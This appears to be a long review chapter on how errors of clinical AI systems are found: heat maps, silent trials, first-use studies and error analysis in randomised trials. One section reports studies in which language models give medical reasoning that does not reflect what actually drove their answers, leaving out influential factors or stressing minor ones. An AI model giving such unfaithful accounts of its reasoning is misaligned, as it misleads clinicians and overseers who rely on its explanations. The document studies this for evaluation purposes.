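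Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make a similar recommendation because they doubt the explanations themselves. They describe how failures of current explanation methods can cause problems in decisions about individual patients, which is where their argument is strongest. A heat map may be informative for most patients but wrong for a particular one, and the clinician could discover this only by already knowing how the model reached its answer. They therefore recommend rigorous testing, on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

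They share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but propose a different remedy. Testing also cannot show whether an individual output is correct, only how often a system is wrong. Experiments can show whether explanations help clinicians recognise wrong outputs. If they do, that would be a reason to provide them, even if they are sometimes unfaithful.

### Heat maps in front of clinicians

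Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a known shortcut. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They judged two cases without AI and six with it, and three of those six showed predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI predictions with or without heat maps.

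The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the biases. One version of the model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. A second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third did so for COPD whenever the X-ray had a particular image filter applied. Each participant saw only one of these biases.

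Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with AI, with 95% confidence intervals:

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have offset less than two-thirds of the harm.

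Some of the heat maps contained a strong clue to the bias. The maps for the model biased by age highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density changes with age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The clinicians in the study also saw only three biased predictions each, so they had little chance to learn what a suspicious map looks like. The filter was probably even harder to detect, because it altered the whole X-ray and a heat map would have had no single place to highlight.

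Other experiments have not found much more benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from another look at the scan, because the neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last. The reviewers judged only eight studies, about 16% of those they assessed, to be at low risk of bias.

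Explanations can also look useful in an experiment because it includes no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants received only correct advice. An explanation that only made people more willing to agree with the advice would also have raised their accuracy.

However, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that some explanations of wrong AI predictions helped people without medical training who were reading radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people's judgements shifted towards the correct answer after they saw the explanation. The explanation may have prompted them to think again. Clinicians might respond in the same way, but they are less likely to start from a guess.

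### Whether a language model's reasoning is faithful

Researchers can't tell whether a language model's reasoning is faithful just by reading it, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted steps one at a time from models' reasoning about medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and deletions improved answers about as often as they harmed them. Much of the reasoning may therefore have justified an answer the model would have given anyway. However, the test can miss a step that matters if another step repeats its point.

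*Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed facts in medical licensing exam questions to measure how much each fact influenced a model's answers, then compared this with the influence that the model's explanations implied. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77. On one example question, the newer GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27, so Claude's explanations tended to stress the facts that mattered less. Test results usually had a large influence on the models' answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

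In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), researchers rewrote clinically important parts of medical questions. In about 73% of these cases, the model's reasoning did not reflect the change and its answer stayed the same. In one example, the reasoning still described the condition as "acute" after the rewrite. A careful clinician could catch this mistake by comparing the reasoning with the patient's notes. It is harder to catch the influence of a factor that the explanation leaves out, and *MamaReason* (2026) cites two studies showing that models' explanations can omit factors that affected their predictions.

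Asking again, or asking another model, does not confirm that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 licensing exam questions and found that consistent answers, and agreement between models, can hide reasoning that differs or that the models supplied after the fact. Expert ratings don't confirm it either, because they measure the medical quality of the reasoning. The protocol *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) states this limit for its own rating scale.

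An AI can give a correct answer with bad reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most of the human participants missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence. A doctor who rejected the diagnosis because of the poor reasoning would have made an error.

The tests that measured faithfulness mostly used exam-style questions, which are shorter and tidier than hospital records. Newer models may also do better or worse. Still, the results give clinicians good reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

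### Whether reading the reasoning helps

Unfaithful reasoning might still help clinicians if it contained mistakes they could spot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. The radiologists worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

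Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The results give that conclusion little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a single diagnosis. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. In cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis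 that adjusted for correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the cause of the advantage remains unclear. Each of these formats included only four or five wrong diagnoses, too few to measure error detection precisely.

When GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, and the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. This was the most surprising result, because doctors list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. The justifications may have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

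Links to published sources give the clinician something outside the model to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with the system's answer and sources. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

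Among 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one cited source that supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. Relying on well-supported answers was therefore reasonable, but it also led physicians to accept some wrong answers. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the system's answer.

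That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the citations may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge answers and sources separately. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. Still, the result fits an earlier finding by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

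### Explaining an error after it has happened

Investigators who study a known error can use much less reliable explanations, because they already know that the output was wrong and have time to compare it with many others. An explanation that is right only half the time could badly mislead a doctor who has to treat a patient within minutes, but an investigator can test it and discard it if it fails.

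People may also notice a pattern across a hundred heat maps that they would easily overlook in one. An investigator who compared the Michigan model's maps for patients over 80 would probably notice that it kept highlighting bone. Although Rudin criticizes after-the-fact explanations, she argues that one would have exposed the pneumonia model's reliance on the word "portable", which appeared on some X-rays and indicated the type of equipment. She is probably right about a printed word, but the other cues that identified the hospital were spread over most of the film, and a heat map that covered all of it might not have looked suspicious.

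Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the left-right markers. This also works for language models. Suppose a model recommends the wrong drug and an investigator suspects a misleading phrase in the referral letter. She runs the case ten times with the phrase and ten times without it. If the model makes the error eight times with the phrase and once without it, the phrase very probably contributes. Asking the model why it made the mistake gives much weaker evidence, because the reply is newly generated text and may not reflect the real cause any more accurately than the original reasoning did.

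This kind of test requires the exact input and the same software version. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should state the version and whether it changed during the trial, but a hospital that keeps only the final letter or diagnosis cannot rerun the case. Most of the evidence that explanations help investigators comes from individual successes, which do not show how often heat maps led investigators to pursue the wrong cause.

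Some errors will remain unexplained, such as the displaced fracture that the hip system missed. But hospitals can act on a pattern of errors without knowing its cause, as the hip team proposed for patients with deformed bones.

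## Silent trials and small first-use studies

Audits and experiments rely on cases that someone has already selected and cleaned. In a silent trial, which some researchers call shadow mode, investigators run the AI system on patients' data as it arrives in the hospital but withhold the outputs from the people giving care, so patients get their usual treatment. Later, investigators compare the stored outputs with what clinicians did and what happened to the patients.

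The investigators first freeze the system so that every output comes from the same version. Software can then do much of the remaining work. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs silent trials of AI systems that read digital images of tissue slides. At set intervals, the program searches for new eligible cases and sends each slide to the model. It stores the result with the model's version, logs any failure and lets investigators add information that arrives later. Three institutions used it for silent trials of a model that predicts from a stained slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Investigators can use such records to rerun a puzzling case with the same slide and model version.

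### Errors that appear only with live data

Developers who build a model from old records can see the whole of each record, including results that came in after the moment of prediction. Suppose a sepsis model uses a blood test that the record dates to 8 a.m., when the nurse drew the blood, but the laboratory didn't return the result until 10. In an audit of old records, the model would have the result at 8, but on the ward it would have to predict without it until 10. Campanella and colleagues include this problem among the failures that retrospective studies can miss.

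The choice of patients can cause similar trouble. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a framework for connecting models to electronic medical records, says silent deployment can reveal that developers excluded patients for reasons known only after the prediction. For example, they might have left out everyone whose chest pain turned out to come from a broken rib. An emergency department can't exclude these patients when they arrive, so the model has to score a kind of patient absent from its training data.

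Live data can also arrive late, out of order or not at all. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned a silent trial of a model that uses signals from bedside monitors to estimate which children in intensive care are deteriorating. When they tested the connection to the monitors, half the messages arrived within five seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than a minute. A delay that long could matter for a child whose heart is about to stop, though it may not for one who is declining slowly.

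An accuracy figure can hide such failures if it covers only the outputs that the system managed to produce. Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible, but the system returns a result in time for only 900 of them and is right on 95% of those:

correct results: 900 × 0.95 = 855

share of eligible patients with a correct result: 855 / 1,000 = 85.5%

A silent trial can measure both figures if the investigators count the patients the system never reached. To do this, they need a list of eligible patients from a source other than the AI system's own log.

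### The kidney trials in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports how a model failed on live data at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model analyses ultrasounds of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery. Doctors usually follow these children with repeated ultrasounds for several years, and sometimes with painful invasive tests. The team hoped to predict from an early ultrasound which kidneys were obstructed, meaning that the child would eventually need surgery.

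They developed the model on 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of that set. From August to December 2020, the clinic treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on their ultrasounds. The table shows the results for the version that used images alone:

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
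| First silent trial (150 patients), original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial (202 patients), retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was no better than guessing. The team found that the trial patients were younger than the earlier ones, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and that more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

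The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the two sets looked different even after the same cropping and adjustment. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.84. No test on the original collection could have exposed this problem, because all of its images had been prepared the same way.

This error was hard to predict but would have been easy to detect, because clinicians would soon have noticed that the model predicted surgery for every patient. If the format had changed on only one of the hospital's ultrasound machines, the errors would have been harder to spot among the correct results.

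Because the team had used the first trial's data to find the correction, they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the model on the original and first-trial data together and ran the second silent trial. The AUC recovered fully, but the specificity did not return to 69%. Of the 711 kidney observations in the second trial, 75 were obstructed, so the model produced roughly:

correct flags: 0.99 × 75 = 74

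false flags: 0.48 × 636 = 305

Only about one flag in five was correct. The team had chosen a threshold that favoured sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be particularly harmful. Still, a clinic that saw only the AUC would not expect so many false alarms.

Kwong and colleagues also compared subgroups, and sensitivity exceeded 90% in each one they could assess. Some of these subgroups were very small. For example, the model caught all six obstructed observations from girls, but a model that missed one in five would also catch all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

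The reference standard was whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. However, the surgeons never saw the model's predictions, so the predictions could not influence that standard. A trial loses this advantage once clinicians start acting on the system's output.

### How thoroughly silent trials look for errors

The Toronto team examined the cause of the failure, compared subgroups, timed the software and surveyed families. A hospital can't assume that other silent trials did as much. Campanella and colleagues report that a 2026 review in *Nature Health* by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues identified 75 silent evaluations from 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the trials varied hugely in their methods and measures. Some relied on measures with little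 clinical use, and others reported only the bare minimum and didn't describe how the model performed in a clinical setting.

Researchers have no formal guidelines for these trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, describes similar variation in how investigators evaluate systems before full use. Passing a silent trial could therefore mean that investigators searched for failure modes, or only that the software ran for a month without crashing. Some fields have barely used silent trials. Hundreds of studies have reported promising AI models for pathology, but Campanella and colleagues say that the only silent trial the review found of a model that reads slides with the standard stain was their own.

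A silent trial can lead to changes even when it reveals no dramatic failure. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The team reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case, a document setting out the evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

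Some predictions are hard to judge even with complete follow-up. If the intensive care model predicts that a child is about to collapse and staff prevent it, the record shows no collapse and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore planned to collect clinicians' judgements at the bedside. Their protocol covered six months in a 42-bed unit and up to 1,200 patients. The evaluators would be medical trainees who worked in the unit but were not responsible for the patients' care while taking part.

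Each evaluator would scan a code at the child's bed and record their own estimate of the risk before the app showed the model's. They could then correct the model's latest estimate and write down why they disagreed. The investigators planned to use these notes to identify which complications the model often missed. Comparing each evaluator's first and second estimates would also show how much the model's estimate had influenced them. But the team intended to judge the model against the corrected value, and automation bias could shift that value towards the model's estimate. The evaluator's first estimate would be a safer reference standard.

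Silent trials include only the patients who happen to arrive during the trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that, before clinical use, investigators also test the system on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal implants or anatomy unlike anything in the training data.

### When a hidden output suggests a missed danger

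Suppose an investigator notices that the model has flagged a probable cancer on an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. The trial's design requires her to withhold the output, but the patient may need treatment.

The case for staying silent is that nobody yet knows whether the output can be trusted. If the Toronto investigators had passed on every warning in the first trial, they would have wrongly alarmed the families of 105 of the 150 children. Warnings would also have changed the care that the trial was supposed to leave alone. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist and co-author of both Toronto papers, has helped develop the case for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, emphasise the value of evaluating AI locally, and a silent trial lets a hospital do this without changing patients' care. On this view, investigators owe patients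 an undisturbed standard of care but not the output of an unproven program.

This argument is weaker when somebody can check the output. *Performance of a deep learning tool to detect missed aortic dilatation* tested a program that looks for widening of the aorta, the body's main artery, on chest CT scans. The program was correct on 17,691 scans, including 452 where the widening had gone unreported. The study used old scans, but a silent trial of the same program could produce a similar list while the patients were still under the hospital's care. A radiologist could check each finding by looking at the scan, so it would be hard to defend withholding all 452 just because a computer made them. Passing on the program's findings unchecked would also be hard to defend, because it was wrong on 3% of scans, or about 550.

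Researchers who scan healthy volunteers' brains face a similar problem when they find a possible tumour. *A Just Standard*, which discusses their duties, points out that a data scientist is very unlikely to have the expertise to identify an abnormality on a scan. It also warns that leaving the decision to each researcher will probably lead to different outcomes in borderline cases. Both points apply to silent trials, where the people who see the outputs are often engineers.

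A compromise is to have a clinician outside the treating team promptly review certain disagreements and tell the patient's doctor about any danger they confirm. The doctor would then be acting on a colleague's reading of the scan rather than the model's output. The investigators would need to decide in advance which findings are serious and treatable enough for review, who will review them and how quickly. They could still analyse these patients if they stored the model's output and the original report before the review. This seems the best option for images, although it takes up the reviewer's time. It works less well for a forecast of deterioration, because a reviewer may find nothing at the bedside to confirm or refute it.

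Practical choices can rule out warning patients before anyone discusses whether to warn them. The NHS team anonymised its data and reviewed the outputs retrospectively. Anonymising the data protects privacy, but it can also stop investigators from tracing a patient to warn them, and a review months later may come too late to help.

The answer also affects what investigators should tell patients beforehand. The ethics board for the intensive care trial waived consent because the trial would not alter care and asking every patient would not be feasible. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that investigators should at least inform patients whose data they use in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. This recommendation would not cover a completely silent trial, but it would probably cover one with a plan to report confirmed dangers. In the Toronto survey, 68% of the 44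 respondents supported the use of AI in their care, so investigators should expect some patients to object.

### Small supervised first-use studies

Silent trials can't show how clinicians respond to a system's output. To find out, investigators let a few clinicians use the system under supervision before a larger trial. Studies of chatbots need users even earlier, because a chatbot produces nothing until someone types a question.

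*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a study that falls between a silent trial and clinical use. Five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital tried a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. They made their decisions as usual, consulting the senior physician if necessary, and could ask the chatbot questions only after their decisions were final. They then recorded whether its advice matched the decision they had reached with the senior physician, if they had consulted one. The researchers called this a silent deployment, although the users saw every answer.

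This design tests the chatbot on questions that clinicians actually ask, in their own words. The ethical problem is also easier, because the person who sees a worrying answer is involved in the patient's care. But the comparison with a senior physician was possible only for cases in which the user had sought advice. These were probably the harder cases, so wrong answers to routine questions could go unnoticed. This is verification bias, the distortion that arises when investigators check only some cases against the reference standard. The design also can't show whether a wrong answer would have changed a decision, because the users had already decided.

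Once clinicians see the AI's output before deciding, the study falls under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups contributed to the guideline, which focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones.

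DECIDE-AI calls for more detail about errors than CONSORT-AI does. Investigators should explain how they defined and identified significant errors and malfunctions, then list those they found, whether they came from the system's recommendations, the supporting equipment or the users. For each, they should report how often it occurred, its apparent cause, whether they could correct it and how it might have affected care. They should also report any harm to patients, including indirect harm, as well as how far users agreed with the system, why they departed from its recommendations and whether its advice changed their minds. With all this information, readers could tell whether a nurse caught a wrong output or followed it.

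Like the other checklists, DECIDE-AI sets out what investigators should report but can't make them search thoroughly for errors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes it as the guideline for early evaluation in live care, before the larger trials that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover. Early studies can be scarce. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review that used DECIDE-AI to judge quality, found only six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

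First-use studies can quickly reveal problems that affect most users, such as a confusing screen or a warning that appears after the doctor has already prescribed. They are much less likely to reveal a rare error, because they include few patients. Similarly, if one clinician in ten tends to accept whatever the system suggests, a study with ten users may include no such person, or only one, whose habit may look like a personal quirk. Early users also know that researchers are watching, and the Singapore participants had heard about the chatbot's limitations beforehand. Users in these conditions may check a system's answers more carefully than colleagues who start using it a year later with no briefing.

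## What randomised trials have shown about errors

Randomised trials usually include more patients than first-use studies, but they still reveal individual wrong outputs only if investigators check for them. In most published trials, the investigators do not report checking.

### How many trials analyse errors

Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, reviewed 41 trials published up to October 2021 and found no analysis of performance errors in 38 of them (93%). The other three tested an insulin-dosing system, an app for people with heart failure and a program that assesses skeletal age. The reviewers judged the trials against the CONSORT-AI checklist, which was at most a few months old when 25 of the 41 were published, before 2021. The investigators in those 25 trials could hardly have followed the checklist, although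 they could have studied errors without it.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) concludes that error analysis is still not standard practice. It reviewed 65 trials submitted to journals after the checklist appeared, and 77% satisfied the item on error analysis. However, that is not the share of trials that analysed errors, because a trial could also satisfy the item by justifying the lack of an analysis, and the reviewers counted the item as satisfied when they judged that it did not apply.

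Two more recent reviews cover narrower fields. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found that two of 19 trials adequately reported error analysis. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, the figure was 27 of 74 trial reports, nearly all of them on language models.

| Review | Trial reports | Met the error item | Scoring |
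|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41, all fields | 3 (7%) | Met or not met |
| Martindale and colleagues | 65, all fields | 50 (77%) | "Not applicable" counted as met |
| Zhong and colleagues | 19, primary care | 2 (11%) | Yes or no |
| *Reporting Gaps and Challenges* | 74, generative AI | 27 (36%) | Every part of the item required |

Differences in scoring probably explain most of the gap between 7% and 77%. At least 14 trials appear in both of the first two reviews, and Plana and colleagues found no error analysis in 12 of them. In the second review, only 15 of the 65 trials failed the item. If both teams had judged the shared trials alike, 12 of those 15 failures would be among the 14 shared trials and only three among the other 51, which is hard to believe. The second team probably did not count as failures some trials that the first team had failed.

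The 36% for generative AI is harder to explain, because its reviewers applied the strictest rule. A report had to say how the investigators identified errors, describe cases, discuss the implications and set out how to reduce the risk, or explain why there was no analysis. The reviewers found no significant difference between trials that used written cases and the other trials, even though investigators know the right answers to written cases. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI did not do significantly better either, but there were only nine of them. Investigators may have been more alert to fabricated text because it is a well-known fault of language models.

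Plans for error analysis are also uncommon. Zhong and colleagues found them in five of 21 primary care protocols (24%). Only five of the trials in their review had both a protocol and published results, so the review provides little evidence about whether investigators carry out the analyses they plan.

### Missing details about versions, inputs and users

A trial's report of errors is of limited use if it doesn't state which version of the software made them, because a hospital can't tell whether its own copy has the same fault. In the review by Martindale and colleagues, 20% of trials stated the algorithm's version. The share was 63% for trials in primary care and 23% for trials of generative AI.

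A version name may not be enough to identify the language model a trial tested. "GPT-4" has referred to several models that perform differently. A model can also behave differently on a public website than through a direct connection for programmers, because the website may add hidden instructions. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges* cites a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100% at temperature 0 to 89.4% at temperature 1. Two trials of the same model at different temperatures could therefore find different error rates. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer.

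Investigators also seldom explain what happened when the system received poor data. Plana and colleagues found no such explanation in 38 of 41 trials, and none of the generative AI reports that should have included one did so fully. If a program rejects blurred photographs and the investigators leave those patients out, the results omit a common failure.

Studies often leave out the clinician's response too. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, of which three reported errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as software glitches and poor images. None reported how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the system's recommendations, so readers can't tell whether clinicians caught wrong recommendations, followed them or never received any.

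### What counts as an error in a conversation

Martindale and colleagues had difficulty applying the error item to trials of digital therapeutics, which are treatments delivered by software, such as counselling or rehabilitation. The investigators in these trials rarely analysed errors, and the reviewers found it hard to say what an error would look like, beyond an obviously nonsensical reply. An X-ray program's output can be compared with a later scan, but there is no such test for most of what a therapy chatbot writes.

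Suppose a chatbot tells a depressed student to rest and put off seeing friends until he feels better. This advice might be reasonable after a bad week but harmful after two months of isolation. To judge it, an assessor would need to know the student's history, and perhaps what the chatbot had said on previous days. Even then, experts could disagree. The harm, if any, might be a slower recovery, which many patients also have without using a chatbot.

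Investigators can measure harmful effects instead of wrong replies, as Martindale and colleagues suggest. They also suggest checking whether these effects fall more heavily on some groups of patients, but warn that such effects may be difficult to detect. A comparison of average depression scores could miss a small number of patients whom the chatbot made worse. Investigators can also define a few errors that nearly everyone would recognise, such as failing to respond to a statement about suicide, and search every conversation for them. This would miss subtle errors, but it is better than declaring the whole item inapplicable.

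Other chatbots give factual information, and their errors, such as a wrong dose, are easier to define because they don't depend on who reads them. But the user often can't recognise these errors. Patients or other laypeople were the main users in 38 of the 74 generative AI reports. Only six of the 38 fully explained how the output contributed to users' decisions, compared with all 23 reports on systems for clinicians. The reviewers want an updated checklist that names the kinds of error specific to generative AI, which would at least give investigators common categories for counting errors.

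### The missing review of errors and harms

All these reviews assessed whether trials reported an error analysis. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) is a protocol for a systematic review of the errors themselves. It covers how often errors and harms occurred in randomised trials, how serious they were and how investigators detected them. Where possible, the team also planned to compare the system's error rate with the rate of wrong clinical actions. For example, if a program wrongly suggested a drug, they would check whether the patient received it.

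The team screened 11,913 papers and selected 423 for full reading. They planned to analyse the data and draft the paper between May and July 2024, but the results do not appear to have been published by October 2026. The results can include only what trial investigators looked for and recorded, and in preliminary searches the team found that many trials did not mention adverse events.

*From model failure to system harm*, a review published in September 2026, finds no single estimate in the literature of how often AI harms patients relative to the number exposed to it.

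### How many patients it takes to see a rare error

The median trial in the review by Martindale and colleagues had 186 participants. If half of them were in the AI group, the investigators could observe the system's errors in about 93 patients. Suppose they checked every output and found no errors of a particular kind. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result is:

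1 − 0.05^(1/93) = 3.2%

If no errors occur in a typical trial, the AI's true error rate could therefore still be as high as one in 31 patients. For the generative AI trials, whose median size was 100, the limit is 5.8%, or about one in 17.

The same reasoning shows how many patients investigators would need. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs in one patient per 1,000, they need:

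ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 patients

All of these patients must be in the AI group, so a trial with two equal groups needs about 6,000 patients. The largest trial that Plana and colleagues found had 2,488 participants. If half of them were in the AI group, the trial would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one such error.

A single error rarely reveals a failure mode. The hip fracture team could say little about the displaced fracture because they had only one such case. Investigators would need about 6,300 patients in the AI group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three errors of the same kind at this rate.

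A small trial can also miss errors concentrated in a subgroup. If a condition affects 2% of the trial's population and a system fails on half of the patients who have it, a group of 93 patients has a 39% chance of including no such error (0.99 to the power of 93).

These calculations assume that somebody checks each output against a reliable reference standard. If the investigators check only a random tenth of the outputs, they need 30,000 patients instead of 3,000. If the assessors also recognise only half of the errors they see, that number doubles. Checking only the outputs that clinicians question takes less work, but it misses the errors nobody noticed, which are of most concern here.

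Pooling small trials could help. Thirty-three trials with 93 patients each in the AI group would together provide about 3,000 patients. But this works only if the trials tested the same system, and preferably the same version, and most reports don't state the version.

### How a benefit can hide new errors

A trial with enough patients can still hide errors, because it compares totals. Suppose that clinicians working alone make 500 serious diagnostic errors per 10,000 patients. An AI system prevents 250 of these but causes 150 new ones, either by giving wrong advice that clinicians follow or by distracting them from something they would have noticed:

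errors with AI = 500 − 250 + 150 = 400

The trial found 400 errors in the AI group and 500 in the control group, a reduction of one-fifth. The result would be the same if the system prevented 100 errors and caused none, or if it prevented all 500 and caused 400 new ones. The totals alone don't show how many new errors the system caused, which could be any number from 0 to 400.

The investigators can't tell from the patients' outcomes which errors are the 150 new ones and which are the 250 that would have happened anyway, because each patient received only one kind of care. When a patient in the AI group has a missed cancer, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the clinician would have found it without AI.

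If all the errors are equally serious, patients as a group are better off with the system, and a hospital that rejected it because of the 150 errors would have 100 more errors overall. The difference in errors between the groups is the right figure for deciding whether to adopt the system as it stands.

But hospitals also decide how to use a system and for whom. If most of the 150 new errors happened to patients with metal implants, a hospital could avoid using the system for those patients and gain nearly the full benefit of the 250 prevented errors. The new errors may also be more serious than the ones the system prevents.

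A trial's choice of outcome can also hide errors. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, by Ong, Johnson and Leeson, reviewed 31 randomised trials with nearly 1.7 million patients. Of these trials, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but mostly for intermediate measures of care rather than patients' health. Follow-up lasted less than a year in 65% of the trials. If a system wrongly reassures a doctor about a patient's heart and the patient becomes ill 18 months later, a trial with six months of follow-up will miss the illness.

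### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is unusually well suited to counting missed diagnoses, because programmes can follow women for years afterwards. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial did this with more than 105,000 women screened in Sweden's national programme between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the AI group, a program called Transpara helped radiologists detect suspicious areas and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial tested, among other things, whether removing the second reader would cause more cancers to be missed.

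The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was narrowly short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The analysis showed that cancer detection had not fallen, but it did not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

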